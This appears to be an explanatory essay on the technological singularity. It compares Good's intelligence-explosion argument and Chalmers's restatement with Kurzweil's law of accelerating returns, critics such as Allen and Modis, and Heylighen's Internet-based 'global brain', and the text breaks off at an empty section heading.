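# The technological singularity and networked intelligence: the arguments of Kurzweil, Heylighen and Kaku

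## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for present-day people to follow or predict. In most versions, change speeds up because people build something smarter than themselves, which then builds something smarter still, with each step coming faster than the last. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Forecasts of the date have ranged from 1978 to some centuries from now. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said in July 2026 that the singularity had already arrived.

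A smarter-than-human intelligence could be a computer on its own, or people and machines linked through the Internet or through wires into the brain. Kurzweil, Heylighen and Kaku disagree about whether such links would lead to a singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that information technology improves exponentially, that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that people will have merged with their machines by 2045.

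Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics and complex systems at the Free University of Brussels, expects a different kind of singularity. On his university page, he describes humanity as passing to a higher level of organization and distributed intelligence, which he calls the "Global Brain". In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), he estimated that this change would come around 2040. He argued in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that a single AI could not reach a singularity alone.

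Michio Kaku, an American theoretical physicist and popular science writer, expects slow progress with many obstacles. His main books on the subject are *Physics of the Future* (2011) and *The Future of the Mind* (2014). He foresees a "brain-net" that carries thoughts, memories and feelings between brains, but treats it as a better means of communication rather than a greater mind.

### From a remark to an argument

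The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a second-hand account of a conversation with John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled the conversation in a memorial, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he does not make clear which of them supplied the phrase.

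In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. Ulam doesn't indicate whether he and von Neumann meant the term technically, but if they did, they were picturing a future that nobody can predict from the past. They were not talking about intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who later made the term famous, observed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seems to have had normal progress in mind.

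The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already foresaw an "explosion" once people could set a machine to designing a better machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

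Good also expected such machines to communicate so closely that they would act as one, whereas human committees are limited to "the slow medium of speech". He thought it would then be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. So even in this early version of the idea, the intelligence that explodes might be a network, though one without people.

The statement that everyone quotes came in 1965, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the idea into a few sentences. Laid out as premises, with one step that he left implicit, they run like this:

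1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on. (This is the implicit step.)

Conclusion: once one ultraintelligent machine exists, an "intelligence explosion" follows, human intelligence falls far behind, and people need never invent anything else.

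Later quotations often omit Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date does not weaken his argument, because none of its premises includes a date.

A critic should question step 4. A machine that designs better than people do will give us one better machine. A long series requires each gain in intelligence to bring enough extra design skill to produce the next gain, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that.

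### Vinge's four routes

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence was for him the essence of the matter. Without it, he thought, fast progress would only leave us with a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed. He named four ways of getting there:

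- Artificial intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Computer networks plus humanity: large networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Amplified human intelligence: the interface between person and computer becomes so intimate that we may reasonably call the user superhuman.
- Biomedical improvement of the natural human intellect.

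The idea of the singularity included a route through networks from the start, and Vinge took it seriously. He discussed networks and interfaces together under the name Intelligence Amplification, and he thought this was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Some of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted local networks that would make a group of people more effective than its members, with the group regarded as a "combination organism". He judged that the worldwide Internet was moving fastest of the projects on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

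Vinge's evidence for this was thin. He had the impression that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where system administrators got help from one another. He also drew a comparison with the biosphere, seen as a giant processor of data. But he did not explain how technicians quickly answering each other's questions would add up to an entity smarter than any of them. Heylighen's theory offers a mechanism for this, where Vinge had only the image of waking up.

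### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered at least three theses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, found it "very annoying" that people mixed them together. In a blog post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated them and gave each a mild and a strong form.

He associates the thesis of accelerating change with Kurzweil. According to this thesis, new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few will underestimate it. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can tell roughly when a given technology will arrive.

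The event horizon is Vinge's thesis. Humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and when that ends the future will differ in kind from anything we know. In the strong form it is absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. (The example cuts both ways, I'd add on the reader's behalf: a weak player cannot name the next move but can safely bet on who will win.)

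The intelligence explosion is the version of the singularity associated with Good and Yudkowsky. Minds make technology, and once technology makes better minds, those minds can make still better technology. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before it reaches physical limits.

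Yudkowsky argued that the mild forms support one another but the strong forms tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict a figure for 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, because the forecaster is trying to predict what minds smarter than any human will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because designers that think at the speed of transistors rather than neurons should outpace a trend set by humans. Anyone who dates the singularity from a smooth curve therefore has to explain why the curve would stay smooth once the singularity begins, a problem that is clearest in Kurzweil's case.

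Heylighen fits none of the three neatly. He gets his date by extending a curve, but he expects that date to mark a change in how people and machines are organized.

### Four kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of the growth curve, and using "exponential" loosely obscures important differences between curves. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time, so every doubling takes equally long. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the example of bacteria with unlimited food, where one becomes two, then four, then eight, doubling every few hours. In double exponential growth, the doublings come faster and faster, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a definite date. An S-curve speeds up at first, then slows and levels off at a limit.

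All four start at 1 in the table. The value in the double exponential row doubles once in the first step, twice in the next, then four, eight and sixteen times.

| Growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | doubles every step |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion | enormous, always finite |
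| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite | no value |
| S-curve with a limit of 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | creeps up toward 20 |

Only the hyperbolic row contains a mathematical singularity, yet its values are the lowest of the four at every step from 1 to 4. A curve's apparent steepness is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a singularity ahead. The S-curve stays close to the exponential for the first two steps, so the two are hard to distinguish from early data alone.

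In a famous real case of hyperbolic growth, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960 fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. They found that the population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has just passed. Hart explains that their reasoning started from an advantage people have over bacteria, the ability to think. On their curve, each doubling takes roughly half of the time left before that date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

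The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the original paper had an error margin of five and a half years either way. That margin has not run out, but the formula has already failed. It fitted two thousand years of history but matched the real population only until the 1990s, a few decades before its predicted singularity. This is a reason for caution about Heylighen's date of around 2040, which also comes from a hyperbolic model.

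A version of the same curve applies to AI. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls it the "speed explosion" and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are human-level AIs running on those same computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity, but he thinks it could go far beyond human capacity first.

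Vinge had described the opposite outcome. He wrote that if the brain turned out to compute far more than most researchers assumed, hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Progress would then follow an S-curve, producing very powerful machines, none of which ever "wakes up".

### Chalmers's version of the argument

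Good's argument is only a few sentences long and leaves so much implicit that it is hard to criticize precisely. Chalmers restated it as explicit premises, so that a critic has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, because the brain is a machine that we should be able to simulate and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, because engineers can usually improve the methods they use to build something. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of that, by Good's loop of machines designing better machines. It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise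 is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good assumed this without stating it, and Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He also notes that it could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep rising forever but never get much more than a fifth above its starting point.

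Chalmers counts brain implants and technologically extended minds as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with such additions would qualify as AI+. But he suspects that this enhancement would be at best a first stage, because a biological core limits the speed of the whole system.

The argument drew 26 published commentaries, including one from Kurzweil and one from Heylighen. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers grouped Kurzweil with the four wholehearted supporters of a singularity and Heylighen with the seven wholehearted skeptics. Heylighen is a skeptic only if "singularity" means an explosion of the kind Good described, inside a series of machines. In his own forecast for 2040, he uses the word for a change in the whole network.

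## Kurzweil: accelerating technology and the merger of people with machines

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) that evolution has been speeding up since the first living cells appeared, that technology continues the process by faster means, and that intelligence beyond the human level will be its next stage. On this view, the feedback that Good expected to begin with a machine cleverer than any person has been running since life began.

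Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that change will continue at its present pace. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so people who remember only the last few years expect a straight line. He estimated in 2001 that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. A century of progress at the rate of 2000 would then take only 25 years: ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and five at eight times, or 20 + 40 + 40. Continuing the sum to 2100 gives his well-known figure of about 20,000 years of progress in one century. This is a little high, because it applies to each whole decade a rate that progress reaches only at the end. A smooth doubling gives about 15,000. Both figures assume that the doubling continues for a hundred years.

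### How the law works

Kurzweil claims in his law of accelerating returns that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the next. He uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a process.

The feedback comes first of all from tools. DNA let living things record which designs had worked, and later evolution built on that record. Engineers now use computers to design the next generation of computers. Each stage starts with better methods than the one before, so it takes less time.

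Spending creates a second feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it, so growing budgets add to the progress that better tools bring. Kurzweil wrote equations for the combined effect and concluded that growth is double exponential.

Kurzweil calls a particular method of improving a technology a paradigm. His standard example is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. He accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve and eventually stops producing gains. But he argues that inventors switch to another paradigm when one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

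In a short statement of his law of accelerating returns for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil explained that "order" grows, meaning how well information fits a purpose, and that order differs from complexity. A scientific theory that unites several older ones may be simpler than they were but have more order.

In Kurzweil's account, major advances in life and technology have taken less and less time. The first steps of life took billions of years, and the major steps of the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* evolved in hundreds of thousands of years. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, a paradigm shift around the year 1000 took a century or two, and by 2001 one took a few years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided this history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology,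 the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a universe that "wakes up".

### Forty-nine machines and five paradigms

The best evidence for the law is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. He used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line, and the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling about every year by 2001.

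The machines belong to five paradigms.

| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical | calculators for the 1890 US census |
| Relay | a British code-breaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tube | the CBS television computer that predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Transistor | computers for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuit | the personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

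Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last row. Critics often treat it as the whole argument. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, calls it the key to Kurzweil's claim that computers will outstrip the human mind. But Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth paradigm. So the end of Moore's law would not refute him, though a long gap before the next paradigm would. (How his hardware forecasts have fared is a separate question.)

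### From fast computers to human-level AI

To predict when growing computer power would match the human brain, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations the brain performs. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023.

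Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain is rough, but exponential growth means that even a large error would change his forecast date only slightly. If computing power doubles every year and the brain requires a hundred times more than he estimated, the date would be less than seven years later.

Kurzweil acknowledged that fast hardware is not enough, because intelligence also requires software. In 2001 he called copying the design of the brain the "most compelling scenario" for supplying it. He thought researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain or, by about 2030, send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one.

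Kurzweil thought that a machine that reached human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", because computers are faster than neurons, remember perfectly and can share what they learn. A person who has learned French cannot copy that knowledge into a friend's head, but after Kurzweil's researchers had spent years training one computer to recognize speech, anybody could load the result onto another in seconds. This sharing between machines is the part of his case that depends most on connection.

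### Why people merge with the machines

Kurzweil thinks people will want to join their brains to machines, since a brain takes in books and websites slowly. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a set of essays he chose for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes tiny robots, or nanobots, that would enter the bloodstream without surgery, travel to the brain and exchange signals with neurons. Artificial intelligence would then work in billions of places in the brain, rather than through one "thin pipe" between brain and computer, and a person would have a million times as many connections as the hundred trillion or so in a brain today. He regards cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's disease as early steps, though the amount of information such devices can carry is a separate difficulty.

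*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) places the extra thinking in the cloud, on remote computers. According to expanding.mind's outline of the book, nanobots would link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to virtual neurons outside the skull, so the skull would no longer limit the size of a mind. Evolution added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, whereas the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 16 months, so the artificial part of the mind would soon do nearly all the thinking.

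That is Kurzweil's best answer to Chalmers's suspicion that a biological core would slow the whole system. But a small, slow part can still delay everything if every thought has to pass through it. As the cloud thinks more independently, the brain's slowness matters less, but it also becomes harder to say that the person is doing the thinking.

Kurzweil insists that the result is still a human civilization, because we already live in what he calls a "human-machine civilization" and the new intelligence would derive from human designs. He also thinks that a person is a pattern rather than a particular set of molecules, like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. He called a person "a mind file" in a *Rolling Stone* interview quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

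Kurzweil argues that a perfect copy of him would share his pattern but would not be him, since he could still be standing next to it. Replacing his brain bit by bit ends in the same state as making the copy and destroying the original, so gradual replacement seems to be the end of him too. Yet his body already replaces its own molecules all the time. He leaves this puzzle open, and it applies to the merger he recommends because that merger is a gradual replacement.

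In Kurzweil's argument, technology accelerates because machines help to design better machines, and human-level AI arrives whether or not anyone has connected it to a brain. The links between people and machines are therefore less central to the argument than the word "merger" suggests, and mainly determine who benefits from the intelligence.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he first predicted that human-level AI, meaning a computer that can do basically anything a human can, would arrive in 2029. He says in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* that Stanford then organized a conference of a thousand people to discuss the forecast, and they estimated it would take a hundred years. He now considers his date "conservative".

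Kurzweil expects the singularity to follow in 2045. He predicts that growth will then be extremely fast but not infinite, and wrote in 2001 that in mathematical terms there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". After the writer Kevin Kelly criticized the 2005 book, Kurzweil explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where density is finite but outsiders can hardly see any further.

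A smooth growth curve can still surprise people. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, went from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew at the same rate, from 10 million to 80 million nodes, and this time the growth changed the world.

The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, are hard to explain. He once imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. One year of their work would be like a millennium, and they would use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still. If anything like this began soon after 2029, it is unclear why the singularity would take until 2045. The later date makes sense if progress depends mainly on hardware, since he expected the computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than a simulated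 brain requires. But human designers produced that hardware trend, and Yudkowsky objects to extending such a trend past the arrival of smarter designers. His objection suggests that if Kurzweil's first date is right, the second should be earlier.

He has kept to both dates. In an interview with the *Moonshots* podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that many things in 2026 would remind us of human-level AI but that we "really won't be convinced" yet. On the same podcast in January 2026, he set the standard for 2029 as expert performance in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. He added that the singularity requires people to become a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI, so powerful AI outside our heads would not count.

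Kurzweil's predicted dates have changed less than his description of the singularity. In 2024 he expected intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. He also described 2045 to BBC Science Focus as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which sounds more like Good's intelligence explosion than a merger of people with machines.

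### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity might not arrive by 2045 even if the hardware curve continued. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had barely started.

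Allen and Greaves doubted that science would accelerate, because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. This challenges the first step of Kurzweil's law, his assumption that each discovery makes the next one easier.

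In their view, copying without understanding would not help much either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight you could not simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy unless you also knew how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. He had already given his main answer to this kind of objection in his reply to Kelly, where he argued that the genome contains the design of the brain and holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes once you strip out its repetitions. The design must therefore be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, which grows by repeating a few patterns with random variations. On this view, much of the variation that impressed Allen and Greaves is noise. In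 a passage reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil adds that researchers already have working models of several dozen brain regions, and that the processing in a region is often simpler than the neurons that make it up.

The genome argument sets an upper limit on how much information the brain's design contains, but it is weak evidence about how hard the design is to understand. Biologists have had the human genome sequence for more than twenty years, and nobody can work out from it how a brain reasons. A short description can be very hard to decipher, so I think Allen and Greaves have the stronger argument about the brain.

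Their conclusion about AI, however, also requires the third route to fail. The language models of the 2020s came from that route. Engineers trained large artificial networks on text without first working out how the brain handles language, much as people built aeroplanes without simulating a bird. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits the breakthrough to cheap computation from around 2010. So the brake may well slow neuroscience without stopping AI. That outcome favors Kurzweil's date over Allen's doubts. It does not favor the method Kurzweil found most compelling, although he wrote in 2006 that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms.

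### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, attacked the curve itself. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. In an S-curve of the standard kind, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

rate = a × X × (1 − X/M)

Here X is the present level, M is the ceiling and a is a constant. While X is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. By the time X reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is visibly too high, by 15%.

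Modis estimated from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that a growing quantity starts to have a serious impact on society at about 7% to 13% of its ceiling. He concluded that if computing is at that stage now, it can grow at most fourteenfold more, far too little for a singularity.

The same rule would have failed in the past. Around 1990 a leading chip had about a million transistors, and computers had already changed offices and factories. A fourteenfold limit would have stopped chips at 14 million transistors, yet Modis's chart runs into the billions. His other ceilings show how hard it is to estimate M from early data. He thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He fitted one S-curve to population data from the twentieth century, and it levels off in the twenty-first. Another, fitted to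 the last two thousand years, levels off at 1.75 trillion people around 2700.

Modis's argument about chains of S-curves is stronger. Kurzweil says that a new paradigm takes over from the old one, but Modis (2011) pointed out in *There will be no singularity* that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next. He also argued that a chain of small S-curves can form one large S-curve with its own ceiling. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find.

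Kurzweil takes ever shorter intervals between innovations as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign that a technology is nearing exhaustion. In Modis's model, the small S-curves last longest at the middle of the large one and get shorter as it approaches its limit. He estimates that a technology is about 87% exhausted if new products replace old ones three times as often as they used to. But his table gives equally short cycles near the start of the large curve, so short intervals alone cannot show which of them is right.

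### The choice of milestones

Modis had collected the data for one of Kurzweil's charts. He had gathered 302 turning points in the history of the universe from various timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He acknowledged that he had added the dates to one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some entries came from a class assignment a biology professor had posted online.

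To measure change, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and divided that importance by the time until the next one. He then fitted two curves. On the exponential fit, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. On the S-curve, the next was due in 2033 and the following one in 2078. He later reported, in an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

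This test is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than it looks. Modis's "exponential" rises with the number of the milestone, not with the calendar year. Each gap is a little under half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, so the growth is hyperbolic, which Kurzweil does not predict. Kurzweil uses the milestones only to show that change has accelerated, and when the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of these charts into the future, he called the extension "utterly invalid". Modis also decides what counts as a milestone, and others might nominate CRISPR gene editing (2012) or the transformer (2017), the network design behind today's language models.

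Modis raised a worse problem, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will be crowded near the present. A friend, for example, told him that he should have included Facebook. He thought this bias alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern, in which case the milestones do not even establish that change is accelerating. The objection does not apply to the chart of 49 machines, which is based on measured speeds and prices.

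### A trend or a mechanism?

Even a well-measured trend can stop. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, objected that Kurzweil sees exponentials everywhere, and a forecaster who looks for them will find many. Randy Isaac of IBM suggested that Moore's law in particular was "a set of industry expectations and goals". If so, the trend will last only as long as companies can afford to meet those goals.

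Kurzweil can use his chart to answer Isaac, since nobody in 1920 was following a schedule for instructions per second. He can also point to causes behind the trend, because better computers help engineers design better ones and cheaper computing attracts investment. These causes explain why growth within a paradigm can be fast.

They do not explain why a new paradigm should be ready when the old one fails. In 2001 Kurzweil listed nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as candidates for the next one. Having many candidates makes a successor more likely, but does not guarantee that any will be cheap enough in time. For that he relies on history, but computing has changed paradigm only four times. The law's claim that growth will continue past the limits of each paradigm is therefore the part least supported by a mechanism.

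### What the argument assumes

About feedback:

- Better tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, in software as well as in hardware.
- Spending on computing keeps growing as computing gets cheaper.
- Growth stays close to the historical curve even after machines take over the design work.

About limits:

- Whenever one paradigm runs out, another is ready without a long lull.
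- The chain of paradigms has no ceiling of its own before the middle of the century. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he expects this to matter only "within a couple of centuries".
- Brains can connect to computers closely enough, and by 2045, for people to share in the growth without slowing it down.

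## Heylighen: the Internet as a global brain

Heylighen's global brain is the intelligence of all the people and machines that the Internet connects. He expects it to grow as the connections improve, without anyone having to build a superhuman machine first. It starts from links that people already have, whereas Kurzweil's merger requires a new kind of link into the brain.

The idea of a global brain is older than the Internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it to three traditions. Organicists such as Herbert Spencer saw society as a living thing. Encyclopedists such as Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells wanted a universal network of knowledge. Emergentists such as the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected a mind above the human level to evolve. Heylighen adds a chain of causes that could lead to a global brain, beginning with ordinary competition.

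### From efficiency to contact

When firms, tools or ways of working compete, the one that gets more from the same resources tends to win, and the rest copy it or disappear. In the long run, society does ever more with ever fewer resources, which Heylighen calls "ephemeralization", a word he borrows from Buckminster Fuller. The process reinforces itself because efficient tools make new ideas easier to test and leave people more time for research.

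His most striking example is the speed of information. A letter of 10,000 bytes that spends a month on horseback travels at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph managed about 3 bits per second, and the first links between computers in the 1960s managed 300. By 2007 the best fiber-optic cables carried billions, an improvement of about a hundred billion times in two centuries. (This flatters the cable somewhat, since a courier could carry a whole bag of letters.)

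Heylighen describes such gains as a reduction in friction. If you hit the first in a row of billiard balls, each ball passes on a little less energy than it received, until the movement stops. On a smoother table, the movement reaches more balls. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) gives the example of a poor harvest that affects production in a second country, the stock market in a third and employment in a fourth.

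Because people's actions now reach further, they can interfere with more strangers. Heylighen calls this interference social friction. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow crossing can block each other completely, but a simple priority rule lets both through. He expects trial and error to produce more and more such rules and institutions, because people who spend less effort obstructing one another have an advantage.

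### Cooperation through traces

Heylighen thinks coordination can grow without the usual work of designing a rule and persuading others to follow it. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, so the next animal finds the same route easier and flattens it further. Eventually a path forms, although no animal meant to make one. This is an example of stigmergy, in which one agent changes the shared environment and the change prompts another agent to act. Biologists introduced the term to describe how termites build.

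At first the animals shape the field. Later each animal changes it very little, and the network of paths largely determines where they go. Heylighen calls the field a "medium" at the start and a "mediator" at the end, and he expects the Internet to change in the same way. In 2007 that change was far from complete. He admitted that a useful discovery posted online could change the world within days, but would more likely be buried under other people's posts.

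Heylighen distinguishes two kinds of stigmergy. The quantitative kind ranks options that already exist. Suppose someone looking for cold remedies follows six links before finding a good page, then links to it from her own site. Her visitors can now reach it in one step, and some of them add links too. Google's PageRank algorithm turns such links into a ranking. In simplified form, each page divides its score among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 10 and five links gives 2 points to each, while a page with a score of 1 and two links gives half a point to each. The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but a computer can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the scores settle. Links that people added only to help their own visitors therefore also help strangers search.

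Qualitative stigmergy produces something new. Heylighen's example is Wikipedia, where one reader fills a gap in an article and a later reader corrects the wording. When two editors disagree, they may keep reversing each other's changes until someone, often a third person, finds a compromise. Good passages tend to outlast bad ones, much as in natural selection. The site keeps all earlier versions, so an accidental deletion does no lasting harm.

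Wikipedia fits the theory less well than Heylighen suggests. He wrote that it needs no hierarchical control or direct communication, but it has discussion pages and administrators who can lock articles and block users. It also forbids original research, which makes it an odd model for creating new knowledge. Open-source software and science, which he also mentions, are better examples, though both depend on people with the authority to reject a contribution.

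Once one person's solution is in the shared medium, others can use it and improve it, and some of their improvements make the medium itself better, so the next solution spreads faster. In Heylighen's account, this feedback could speed up innovation even if no single mind in the network got any smarter, whereas Good's version requires each machine to be cleverer than the one before.

### How much like a brain?

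Heylighen thinks the Internet resembles a brain in more than name. According to Hebb's rule, neurons that are active in close succession become more strongly connected. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed the same rule for web pages. If many people read page B attentively soon after page A, the link from A to B should get stronger, and links that few people use should weaken. A program could then start from several ideas at once and follow the strongest links. In their prototype, "building", "work" and "paper" together retrieved "office".

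Heylighen compares qualitative stigmergy with conscious thought. People with a hard problem often take notes or talk to themselves, and he thinks this lets specialized parts of the brain, which have few direct connections, react to one another's results. The web gives people a similar shared workspace.

Heylighen points out that the brain has no central controller, which answers the objection that nobody is in charge of the Internet. A better objection is that learning requires a measure of success. A brain strengthens the connections that helped one body get what it needed, but a network that learns from its users strengthens whatever they choose, even when it doesn't help them.

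In 2007 Heylighen called the mechanisms of stigmergy "virtually identical" to those of the brain, but in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, he likened stigmergy to hormones instead. A cell releases a hormone into the bloodstream, and any cell that can detect it may react, much as anyone who reads a public web page may respond to it. A neuron sends its signal to particular other neurons, which Heylighen called the more sophisticated method.

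### A new level of organization

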